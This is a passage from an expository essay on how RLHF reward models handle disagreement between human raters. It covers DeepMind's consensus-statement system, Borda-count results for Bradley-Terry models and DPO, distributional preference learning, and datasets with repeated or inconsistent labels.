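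In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), translation researchers criticized the RLHF work of Christiano, Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues because "the reliability of the signal has not been evaluated". Taken literally, this is too harsh, because Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams had both published agreement rates. It's fairer as a remark about priorities, since the OpenAI teams measured agreement to check on their raters, while Kreutzer and colleagues measured it to decide what kind of question to ask raters.

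### Predicting what each person would prefer

In November 2022, a month before *Constitutional AI*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind published *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They trained a language model to read the opinions of several people who disagreed on a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and write a statement that the group would endorse.

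The researchers wrote 152 questions and had Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, write 3,500 more in the same style. They removed the confusing and inflammatory ones, which left 2,922. They then recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups of four or five, with new people in each session to get a range of views.

Each person in a group first rated a blunt version of the proposal ("We should lower the speed limit on roads") and wrote a short opinion. The language model then wrote candidate statements from those opinions. For training, each group saw six of these statements, and everyone rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they agreed with it and for how well it was written. They then repeated the ratings in a different order.

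The second round of ratings was there to filter people. The researchers dropped anyone whose two sets of ratings didn't match well enough, which removed about a third of the participants from the training data. Unlike in InstructGPT's screening test, a person with very unusual opinions could pass by holding them steadily. As a way to remove noise without removing dissent, this is much better. (It isn't perfect. The statistic they used, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance, so somebody who gave nearly every statement a 6 could score badly without having been careless.)

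Six ratings make 15 pairs of statements. In each pair, the researchers treated the statement the person had agreed with more as the preferred one. They left out pairs with ratings only one point apart because this made training faster and improved the model's predictions, whereas removing labels that raters were unsure about did harm in the summary project. After two rounds, they had 10,434 pairs.

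The data so far look like any other set of comparisons, but the reward model takes one person's written opinion as input, along with the question and the statement. Its score predicts how much that person will like the statement, and the model trains with the usual loss on pairs of statements. The same statement can therefore score high with one opinion and low with another, so two raters who choose opposite statements no longer pull a single score in opposite directions. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' terms, the researchers turned some of the hidden context into an input.

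Jury learning, the 2022 classifier method that Coyne cites, also models each rater individually. The only information Bakker's reward model uses about a person is what they wrote, so it can be applied to people who were not in its training data.

#### Combining the predictions

A group of five gets five predicted scores for each candidate statement, and something has to turn them into one. Bakker and colleagues borrowed a formula from welfare economics. If u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of n people, the welfare of the group is

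W = ( (1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the formula dislikes inequality. With α = 0 it is the plain average, which the researchers call Utilitarian. As α grows, low scores count for more, and in the limit W is the score of the least happy person, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. (At α = 1 the formula breaks down and the geometric mean takes its place.)

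Suppose three people's predicted scores are 6, 6 and 1 for one statement and 4, 4 and 4 for another. The averages are 4.33 and 4, so the Utilitarian rule picks the first statement. The geometric means are 3.30 and 4, and the lowest scores are 1 and 4, so the other two rules pick the second. An ordinary reward model trained on these people's choices would learn a gap of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in favor of the first statement, because two of the three preferred it. It cannot represent how strongly the third person objected, and it has no α to adjust.

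In use, the language model wrote 16 candidates and the group saw the one with the highest welfare. The researchers fine-tuned the model on statements that people had rated as well written, and did not use reinforcement learning. They ignored the agreement ratings during fine-tuning to keep statements with a variety of positions.

#### What they found

More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the full system's statements to those of the same language model with only a prompt. They also preferred the system's statements to other group members' opinions. Even when choosing between their favorite statement and their favorite opinion, they chose the statement 65% of the time. That comparison slightly favors the model, since the people writing opinions weren't trying to find common ground.

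On about half of the questions in the main test, the group had members on both sides. On 41% of those questions, the system produced at least one statement that every member agreed with at least somewhat.

The comparison most relevant to disagreement is between the full system and a version with the same fine-tuned language model but no reward model to choose among candidates. The full system won, and the researchers describe its advantage as similar in size to a 59.4% win rate they had measured in a different test. So the individual predictions helped, but not by a lot. The language model had already read all the opinions in its prompt, and it probably did much of the accommodating without the reward model.

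Bakker and colleagues also checked whether the statements depended on the people in the group. They wrote some statements from only three or four of the five opinions, without telling anyone. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the result 0.47 points less on the 7-point scale, but rated the writing about as highly as everyone else did. If the statements had just been bland and sensible, both groups should have agreed with them equally.

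The researchers chose statements with the Utilitarian rule, the Rawlsian rule and the geometric mean, which correspond to different values of α, and asked new participants to rate them. The choice of rule made no reliable difference to the average rating or to the rating of the least happy person. If anything, the least happy person rated the Utilitarian statements higher than the Rawlsian ones. The researchers think one reason is that the Utilitarian system already raised the lowest ratings, which left the other rules little room to improve them.

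The way reward models learn may be another reason. As with any Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all of one person's scores changes nothing in training, but it can change the Rawlsian choice. Adding 4 to the third person's scores in the example above changes the statements' lowest scores to 5 and 4, so the rule switches to the first statement. The average rule's choice stays the same, because the constant raises every statement's average equally. The Rawlsian rule needs scores that are comparable between people to identify the least happy person. The researchers say they assume this comparability "for simplicity", but nothing in the loss ensures it.

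Their results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title might suggest. Ranking statements by predictions for each individual produced statements that people liked more, but the experiment didn't show that a developer could use those predictions to give the minority more or less weight. It also can't show how much the individual predictions improved on an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's pairs, because the baseline left out the ranking step entirely.

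### An exception, or what developers were doing?

The four projects line up like this.

| Project | Date | Ratings per item | What happened to the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, translation | May 2018 | Groups of 14 and 16 raters | Kept as shares for comparisons; adjusted for each rater and averaged for scores |
| Thoppilan and colleagues, LaMDA | January 2022 | Five for quality, three for safety | Cut to a yes or a no at a fixed threshold |
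| Glaese and colleagues, Sparrow | September 2022 | Two per rule, in one study | Merged, so that one objection counted as a violation |
| Bakker and colleagues, consensus statements | November 2022 | Four or five people, each rating twice | Filtered for consistency, then kept person by person |

Of these pipelines, only LaMDA collected several votes on each answer at scale for a general chat assistant, and its developers discarded the disagreements between raters. The two projects that kept them were experiments, one with 800 translations and one with about 10,000 pairs of statements.

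Bakker and colleagues saw their approach as a departure from normal practice. They write that existing methods treat preferences "as if they were homogeneous and static". They consider this reasonable for tasks like summarizing an article, where the facts mostly determine what makes a good summary, but not for tasks like answering political questions.

Five people at DeepMind, including Amelia Glaese and Nat McAleese, worked on both the consensus system and Sparrow, the general assistant described in a paper two months earlier. Both teams started from the same 70-billion-parameter model. Sparrow's reward model gave each answer one score for everybody, while the consensus system's reward model gave it a separate score for each person. People at the lab clearly knew how to keep disagreement and did so when the task called for it, but they didn't build their chat assistant that way.

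There were good reasons not to use the consensus system's method in chatbots. To predict a person's preference, the system needs that person's written opinion on the question at issue, which someone asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet hasn't given. It also needs a group whose members will all receive the same answer. A chatbot usually answers one user at a time, so it only needs to consider what that user wants, without combining different people's scores.

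The study was also expensive, at about £46,000, or roughly £14 per participant. If the 1,524 people who provided training data cost the same as the rest, each of the 10,434 pairs cost about £2. Christiano and colleagues had paid less than one US cent for each comparison of video clips. The gap is partly because writing and rating take longer than watching two clips, but it would still have mattered to a developer who wanted hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

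## What a Bradley-Terry reward model does with raters who differ

DeepMind's consensus system predicted a separate score for each person, but the reward models behind chat assistants learned one score per answer from everyone's pooled labels. With only two answers, the difference between their scores after training equals the log odds of the preference rate. With three or more, there may be no set of scores that fits every preference rate, and training then produces a compromise, which Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out.

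### Ranking answers by their average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labels depend on hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers in the same order as their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers in the set. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

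The theorem holds if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, labels are unlimited, and the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the others. Each label comes from one rater drawn at random, and the training data doesn't identify the rater. Apart from the unlimited labels, this is close to the data that most human-feedback pipelines collected.

The proof is short. Write p(a, c) for the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer c, and P(a, c) for the share that the reward model predicts from its scores. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero for every score, and for each answer a that means

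Σ P(a, c) = Σ p(a, c), summing over the other answers c

So the reward model can be wrong about every single pair, provided its errors cancel out for each answer. The rest follows from the shape of the logistic function. P(a, c) rises with the score of a, so an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, and therefore a higher actual total. (To compare two answers fairly, you also credit each with half a win against itself. The authors add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a minimum exists and doesn't affect the argument.)

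In the same formula, a single label enters the sum as 1 or 0, and its expected value is p(a, c). So having one label per comparison doesn't by itself erase the preference rate, as long as the reward model pools similar comparisons.

The user from earlier who wants comments on a poem could get three kinds of answer. Answer A is pure encouragement, B mixes praise with criticism, and C lists the faults. In this example, 60% of raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40% want criticism and rank them B, C, A.

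A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. A is the Condorcet winner because it wins every head-to-head vote. But B has the highest average win rate, at 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. The reward model ranks B first, with scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
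| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by 18 percentage points, and the one for A against B favors the wrong one. The totals are still right. A's two rates, for example, add up to 1.2 in both columns.

B may be a reasonable choice, since everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters rank A last. But the example shows that pooled training differs from majority rule. The 40% changed which answer came first, even though nobody recorded who they were or how the votes on any one comparison had split.

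The Borda winner and the majority winner can differ only when raters compare at least three kinds of answer. If a prompt has two answers and the reward model treats it in isolation, the two winners are the same.

Borda count can also reward raters for lying, as voting theorists have long known. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, the win rates would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and their favorite, A, would win. Hired raters have little reason to do this, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to influence the trained model could.

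### How much people care

The theorem explains why the reward model scored Pell Grant information low in the college-advice example. Only 20% of users chose it, so its Borda count was low. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare that ranking with a ranking by expected utility, which is the average benefit over all users.

Suppose reading about the grant leaves each high-income student 1 unit worse off and each low-income student 20 units better off. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. If low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, and the chatbot shouldn't mention it. In both cases 20% of users choose the grant answer, so the labels are the same.

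They prove that this problem is general. Suppose everyone values answer A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B's average value is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B's average value is −1. Both populations split 50/50 on every comparison of A and B, so no learning method can use comparisons to distinguish them, however many labels it gets. Any method that outputs a ranking therefore gets the order of the average values wrong for at least one population.

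The reward model can fail to put the answer with the highest average benefit first even when the majority favors the better answer in every pair. The paper shows this in a case with three answers, built much like the poem example. The average benefits are 6, 2.8 and 2, but the reward model puts the second answer first. The first answer gives 60% of people a benefit of 10 and the rest nothing. An answer's Borda count depends only on how many other answers each person ranks below it, so a benefit of 10 counts the same as a benefit of 4.

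That insensitivity isn't always a flaw, because letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide could be dangerous, as the three authors say. They also show that hidden context can be harmless when it adds independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, as when raters are sometimes distracted. Under mild conditions, the reward model's ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. The ranking goes wrong when the disagreement depends on the answer, as with the Pell Grant.

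A small score gap is hard to interpret because the reward model doesn't capture how strongly each rater feels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a population in which 90% of people slightly favor the second of two answers and 10% find it offensive. It assumes that each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with their own scores, so people choose more consistently when they have a stronger preference. The first answer scores 0.5 with everyone, and the second scores 1 with the majority and −10 with the minority.

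About 56% of labels go to the second answer, which gives a score gap of roughly 0.24. The labels would be the same if every person preferred the second answer by that same small gap. A developer would see from the scores two answers of nearly equal quality, even though the second has an average of −0.1 and a tenth of the users would be upset to receive it.

### Does a single label find the majority's favorite?

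Borda count can pass over a Condorcet winner and so serve a majority badly. Social choice theorists generally count passing over a Condorcet winner against a voting rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF doesn't have this defect in practice, because developers collect only one label per comparison.

Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one rater compares each pair of answers to a prompt, though different raters may handle different pairs. Every recorded preference rate is then 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda count depends only on how many of its comparisons it won. An answer that won all of them gets the top score, because every other answer lost at least one. So the reward model always finds the Condorcet winner when there is one. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite the earlier negative results.

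The proof is fine, but it concerns the winner among the recorded labels, because it defines the preference rate as the share of recorded comparisons that an answer won. With one label per pair, the "majority" is one person. The poem example shows how far this can be from a majority of the population when a different random rater judges each of the three pairs.

- A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.
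- B always beats C, so B wins the record whenever it beats A, which happens 40% of the time.
- The remaining 24% of records are cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

Although 60% of people prefer answer A to each alternative, A is the recorded winner in only about a third of cases, and B wins more often. When the recorded preferences form a cycle, each answer has one win, so the reward model gives all three the same score. C then scores the same as B, although every rater thinks C is worse than B.

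In InstructGPT's procedure, by contrast, one rater ranked all the answers to a prompt. A ranking can't be cyclic, so the recorded winner would be A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. That is better for A, but the reward model still finds one rater's favorite each time, and the guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the population.

A reward model is useful because it can score answers that nobody has labeled, which requires learning patterns across prompts. Suppose it is trained on thousands of poems, each with an encouraging answer, a mixed one and a list of faults. If it learned one score for each kind of answer, the relevant rates would be the pooled ones, 60%, 60% and 100%, and by the Borda theorem it would rank the mixed answer first for every poem. The single-label result would apply only if the model fit each prompt's labels separately, which is close to memorizing them. Real reward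 models probably do some of both. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of raters outside its training data almost as well as those of raters in it, which suggests that it learned mostly general patterns.

Xiao and colleagues call the property "largely incidental", a side effect of limited budgets, and warn that it would disappear if developers collected several labels per comparison and trained on each one. In that case they recommend training on the majority vote for each pair instead. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairwise majorities they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule, and it always finds the Condorcet winner among the votes. In the poem example, A would win if every rater in the population voted. With three raters per pair, A would be the recorded winner about 42% of the time and B about 35%, so small panels don't solve the sampling problem.

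Majority voting also discards the preference rate, which worries Xiao and colleagues for a different reason. If three people prefer one answer and two prefer another, they write, a chat model that always gives the majority's choice ignores the other two people. They would rather it gave the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can support this when one set of scores fits all the preference rates. When no set does, they propose aiming for a mixture in which each answer appears roughly as often as raters rank it first.

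For the poem, that would be 60% encouragement, 40% mixed comments and no lists of faults. A chat model that gave answers in proportion to e^score, using the scores above, would produce about 38% encouragement, 51% mixed comments and 11% lists of faults, which no rater would choose first.

The two groups' papers are compatible. An ordinary reward model ranks answers by Borda count, using the preference rates in the data. Those rates are all-or-nothing for each prompt separately but graded if you pool similar prompts. Whether the ranking reflects the majority's preferences depends on how the model pools prompts, and a proof about scores for a fixed set of answers can't settle that.

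### The choice of pairs, and what a rater ID adds

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on the comparisons themselves, using the same logistic loss. In place of a reward model's score, it uses the logarithm of the ratio between the chat model's current probability of giving an answer and its probability before DPO began. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO still favors answers by Borda count. With unlimited data, it raises the probability of the answers with the highest Borda count by the largest factor.

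Their version of the theorem drops the condition that raters compare all pairs equally often, which exposes a problem. An answer's average win rate depends on which answers it is compared with, so the ranking depends on which answers the developer happened to sample. In the poem example, B leads because, unlike A, it always beats C. B ranks first if lists of faults make up more than 20% of the sampled answers, and A ranks first if they make up less. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and C is nobody's favorite.

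This problem persists even with infinitely many labels. It could matter in practice because developers usually get the answers from their own chat model. As the model improves and stops writing one kind of bad answer, the ranking of the remaining answers could change.

To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center. They estimated how much different groups of respondents favored each option, computed the Borda ranking with all options sampled equally, and then varied the sampling. The ranking could change on 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option on 136, or 9%. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight between options was enough. The percentages don't transfer directly to judgments of chatbot replies, but they suggest that the choice of pairs matters for a substantial minority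 of questions.

One of the paper's questions asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle as their next purchase. With equal sampling, the option that ranked first overall was the second or third choice of each political group. The paper's term for this tendency is "mediocrity promotion". In its constructed example, a third of people love long summaries, a third love short ones and a third mildly prefer medium length. Medium length wins on Borda count, though on the paper's numbers it beats each rival by only about 50.3% to 49.7%.

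They would prefer to rank answers by the average of people's scores, and they prove that anonymous labels can't reveal that ranking. Their proof covers raters who are sometimes inconsistent. It starts with any population and adds many people who have no preference, while multiplying the original people's scores to keep the overall average the same. The labels get closer to coin flips as the number of indifferent people grows, but the correct ranking never changes. The original population could have had any ranking, so a fixed amount of nearly random data can't identify the correct one.

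Anonymous labels also can't show how much people's scores vary, at least for the broad class of estimators the paper considers. A second label from the same person helps a great deal. For example, raters might split 50/50 between two answers. If nobody has a preference, a rater who judges the pair twice will agree with themselves half the time, but if raters fall into two camps with firm views, each will choose the same answer both times.

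Shirali and colleagues propose a method that needs pairs of labels from the same person, though the two labels may be about different prompts. A second network learns how likely one person is to make both choices. The method uses this probability to estimate how much scores vary between people, then uses that estimate to correct DPO's predictions.

They tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three equally common types of person. Ordinary DPO favored a compromise response, while the correction moved the chat model toward the responses with the highest average score. The correction worked better when they made it stronger than their theory recommends, which suggests the approximation behind it is rough.

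The method is also limited in principle, because it infers how strongly raters feel from how consistently they choose, so it needs raters who sometimes waver. A low-income student might choose the Pell Grant answer every time, whether it was worth 5 units to them or 500. Once a rater's choices are perfectly consistent, you can't learn how much they care from more labels of this kind.

Still, this kind of correction needs little information. The InstructGPT team knew who had labeled what, so their data already contained pairs of labels from the same person. They could have made the correction without paying for more labels if someone had worked it out by then.

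A direct method can do better if every type of person labels every comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that it can then learn the right ranking by training only on the comparisons where all types agree. This works because the odds that everyone chose A, when they all agree, depend on the sum of their individual reward gaps. They also prove that with more than three types, any direct loss that reliably finds the best chat model must ignore the comparisons on which people disagreed. Disagreement still affects the result by determining which comparisons remain. To use all the labels, a developer would have to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

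They tried the agreement method on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, using three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on ordinary labels, with no record of who gave them, still ordered answers the same way as the true average 89.6% of the time. Training only on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%.

All of this takes the average score as the goal, which is a choice about whose interests count. The paper's technical argument for this choice is that weighted sums are the only way to combine people's scores so that adding a constant to one person's scores never changes the ranking. The weakness of the Rawlsian rule in DeepMind's consensus system was that its ranking could change in this way. The paper adds that a policymaker may have good reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

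### Finding spread in anonymous labels

Even without rater IDs, pooled labels contain more than a single score per answer can express. In the poem example, the raters who always prefer B to C split 60/40 both on A against B and on A against C. No set of scores with one per answer fits this, but a simple explanation is that opinions of A vary a lot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that can represent this. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and predicts that the share of raters who prefer A to B is

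Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, the categorical one, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Both train on ordinary comparisons with one label each.

For the poem, you could give B a mean of 1 and C a mean of 0, both with almost no spread, and A a mean of 25 with a standard deviation of 100. This predicts a split of about 60/40 for A against either rival, and near-certainty for B against C, which fits all three rates. (A mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 1,000 would fit them about as well. The labels show that opinions of A vary far more than opinions of B, but not by how much.)

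A developer then has to decide what to do with the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest examining the answers with the widest spread. They also try a cautious rule that ranks each answer by a point near the bottom of its range, the 1st percentile. Under that rule, A would drop from first to last because some people might hate it.

They tested the method on the comparisons that Anthropic released from its 2022 RLHF work. Raters had labeled some of these for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. If you train one reward model on both sets, the objective behind each label becomes hidden context. The objectives conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, because the helpful answer complies and the harmless one refuses.

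To measure hidden context, they calculated what share of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer. A value of 1 would mean no sign of hidden context. The version with means and standard deviations gave 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mix of objectives, even though nobody had told the network that there were two. The absolute values are less informative, because 0.53 is the combined figure in one version and the harmlessness figure in the other.

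The next test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe response. The researchers counted how often each reward model gave the unsafe response the higher score. They also checked how often its scores matched human raters' judgments about which answers to ordinary requests were more helpful.

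| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the unsafe response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious rule | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
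| Categorical, cautious rule | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best result roughly halved the standard model's rate of preferring unsafe responses, from 25.1% to 13.4% (47 pairs to 25), while agreement on helpfulness fell by two points. The gain came from the cautious rule. When responses were ranked by average score instead, both distributional models preferred the unsafe response more often than the standard model did. Knowing the spread of scores is therefore useful only if a developer also decides how to act on it. The cautious rule treats disputed answers as risky, which suits dangerous requests, but for the poem it would mean avoiding the answer that most people like best.

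It's less clear what this experiment tells you about the labels developers actually had. Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained on Anthropic's original labels, but there the context wasn't hidden, because a reward model could infer from the prompt which objective applied. Most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behavior, and most in the helpfulness set were ordinary requests. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the comparisons for the opposite objective, so half the labels in this experiment on human disagreement came from an AI. When GPT-3.5 labeled for the same objective as the original rater, the two agreed 63% of the time, which the researchers say is similar to how often Anthropic's own researchers agreed with its crowdworkers.

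The conflict that the method found was also unusually easy to find, because the two objectives each accounted for half the data and disagreed about a recognizable kind of answer. Differences between raters are likely to be messier. A group that makes up 5% of raters, or one whose tastes differ only on certain topics, would be much harder to detect. Anthropic had also recorded each comparison's objective, so it could have trained separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combined them.

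The experiment shows that pooling anonymous labels leaves some signs of conflict, and that the standard reward model fails to use some of them. It can't show that these signs identify disagreement between people, because a careless rater widens an answer's spread just as a dissenting one does. The formula also assumes that opinions of two answers vary independently, although the same person judges both. The harmlessness labels had a lower figure than the helpfulness labels, which might mean that people differ more about harm, but noisier labels would have the same effect. Testing whether the spread matches real differences of opinion requires several people's labels on the same comparison.

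## What datasets with repeated labels show: how often raters split, why, and what reward models learn

In two large public datasets, several people labeled every comparison, but the first releases gave only one combined judgment for each. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with the datasets' creators to release the individual votes. Their paper, *Diverging Preferences*, examines how often raters split and what a reward model learns when they do.

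### How often raters choose opposite answers

MultiPref contains about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four people. Each person rated one answer slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. The 189 raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants.

HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, has about 12,000 comparisons with three to five raters each, from a pool of roughly 1,000 Scale AI crowdworkers. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues had to work out preferences from the scores. A difference of one point counted as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. (Nvidia had left the items with high disagreement out of its own release, and the researchers put them back.)

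Here, a comparison counts as diverging if raters chose opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, raters on both sides found their answer significantly better. So although a smaller share of comparisons diverged in HelpSteer2, a larger share of those that did had strong preferences on both sides.

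The 39% is a share of comparisons, not the share of people who disagree with the majority. With four raters, each comparison has four chances of including a dissenter. If nobody ever chose a tie and every comparison had the same split of opinion, a split of 88 to 12 would produce at least one dissenter in about 39% of comparisons. This is only a rough guide, because real raters did call ties and the definition leaves out mild disagreements. The two datasets also differ in the number of raters and in what they asked, so you can't conclude from 39% and 24% that Prolific's raters disagree more than Scale's.

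Agreement between pairs of raters was low in both datasets. The measure here is a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. The weighting makes large disagreements count for more. Take the five possible labels in order, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". A disagreement of one step costs 1, and one between the two ends costs 4² = 16. Kappa is then

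κ = 1 − (average cost between raters) / (average cost expected by chance)

MultiPref's kappa is 0.268, which means the weighted disagreement between its raters was 73% of what chance would produce. HelpSteer2's kappa is 0.389, which puts the figure at 61%. If raters had only chosen between A and B, each about half of the time, the same kappas would mean that two raters agreed 63% and 69% of the time. Those rates are a little below the 72% to 73% in OpenAI's two projects, whose raters had been trained or screened, but the scales are too different for a close comparison.

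MultiPref's 39% of diverging comparisons probably doesn't carry over to InstructGPT's data, because the raters, prompts and chat models were all different.

### Why they split

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. Three of them separately coded another 50 from each dataset to check whether they saw the same causes. They agreed moderately well, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 when the whole list of causes had to match. A comparison could have several causes, so the shares for each cause add up to about 160%.

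| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
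| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Many of these look like splits that sensible people would produce. One MultiPref user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and raters compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word one. A HelpSteer2 user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what kind of server it was, and the other started acting like one. Refusals matter in MultiPref partly because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

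Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements are influenced by things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and that most come from individual taste rather than rater error. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), who argue in *Position* that developers should treat variation between raters as valuable in itself, interpret the result more strongly, as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements should count as pure annotation error.

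The coding doesn't fully support that reading. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the chatbots' answers, which raters may miss or judge more or less harshly. The table has no category for inattentive raters, and it's hard to see how a coder could have assigned one. If someone clicked at random on the necklace question, the coder would still see one long answer and one short answer and could reasonably record length as the cause.

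The coding also covered only comparisons that had divided raters. Chatbot answers often differ in length and format, so the same features probably appear in many comparisons on which everyone agreed. If length differs just as often in those, then finding it in 44% of the divided comparisons explains little. The sample is also small, so a figure of 44% could be off by eight points either way even if all 150 comparisons from a dataset went into its percentages. The table is good evidence that most splits can plausibly be explained by people's tastes. Votes from four different people can't show how often that explanation is correct, because that requires asking the same person to judge a comparison twice.

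### Raters who contradict themselves

Kreutzer and colleagues had asked their translation raters the same questions twice. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two newer datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people used the same scale to score how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a language model that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of near-identical prompts rated by the same person. They called the person inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

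In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median rate per person was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM median can be so much higher than 20% only if a minority of consistent people supplied most of the pairs. Someone who appears in two pairs and is inconsistent in one has a rate of 50%, so the median is a weaker guide to the typical rater than it seems.

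Their main argument comes from survey research, where researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. They distinguish several kinds of unsteady answer. A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone with no preference. A **constructed preference** is formed on the spot, so it depends on whatever came to mind. An **artifact** comes from the task itself, for instance when a rater misreads the screen.

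One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which the chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

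The reported rates need more careful interpretation than the examples. PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs include many with the same prompt but different chatbot answers, which can deserve different scores. When the researchers required the same prompt, answer and model, 44 cases remained. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a real but unsettled opinion.

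PluriHarms has a similar problem, since its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other, so they expected some gap in scores. The other three pairs give the cleanest comparison because their prompts meant the same thing, and 29% of their paired scores were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

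Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. Four-fifths of the PRISM pairs reportedly differ by less than 15 points, yet the average gap over all pairs is 23.7. For both to be true, the other fifth would have to differ by almost 60 points on average, but the 44 strictest cases differed by only 35.

If all raters had the same preferences and made independent slips, two raters would disagree exactly as often as one rater asked twice would contradict themselves. The rate of self-contradiction is therefore the amount of disagreement that inconsistency alone could produce. InstructGPT's raters disagreed on about 27% of comparisons. If they had been as inconsistent as PRISM's raters, at 20%, inconsistency could account for almost three-quarters of that disagreement. Counting only the 44 strict cases, which are 6% of the PRISM pairs, would reduce the share to about a quarter, although 6%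 is too low because a fair rate would divide the 44 by the number of identical pairs alone. The 36% rate from PluriHarms is higher than InstructGPT's entire disagreement rate.

A range this wide is inconclusive, and there is good reason to think the higher figures are overestimates, because scores out of 100 can change while a preference stays the same. Someone who scores two answers 87 and 70 on Monday and 54 and 40 on Friday prefers the first answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task than answering the survey questions behind their argument, and that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences. They expect preferences to be least stable on value-laden questions.

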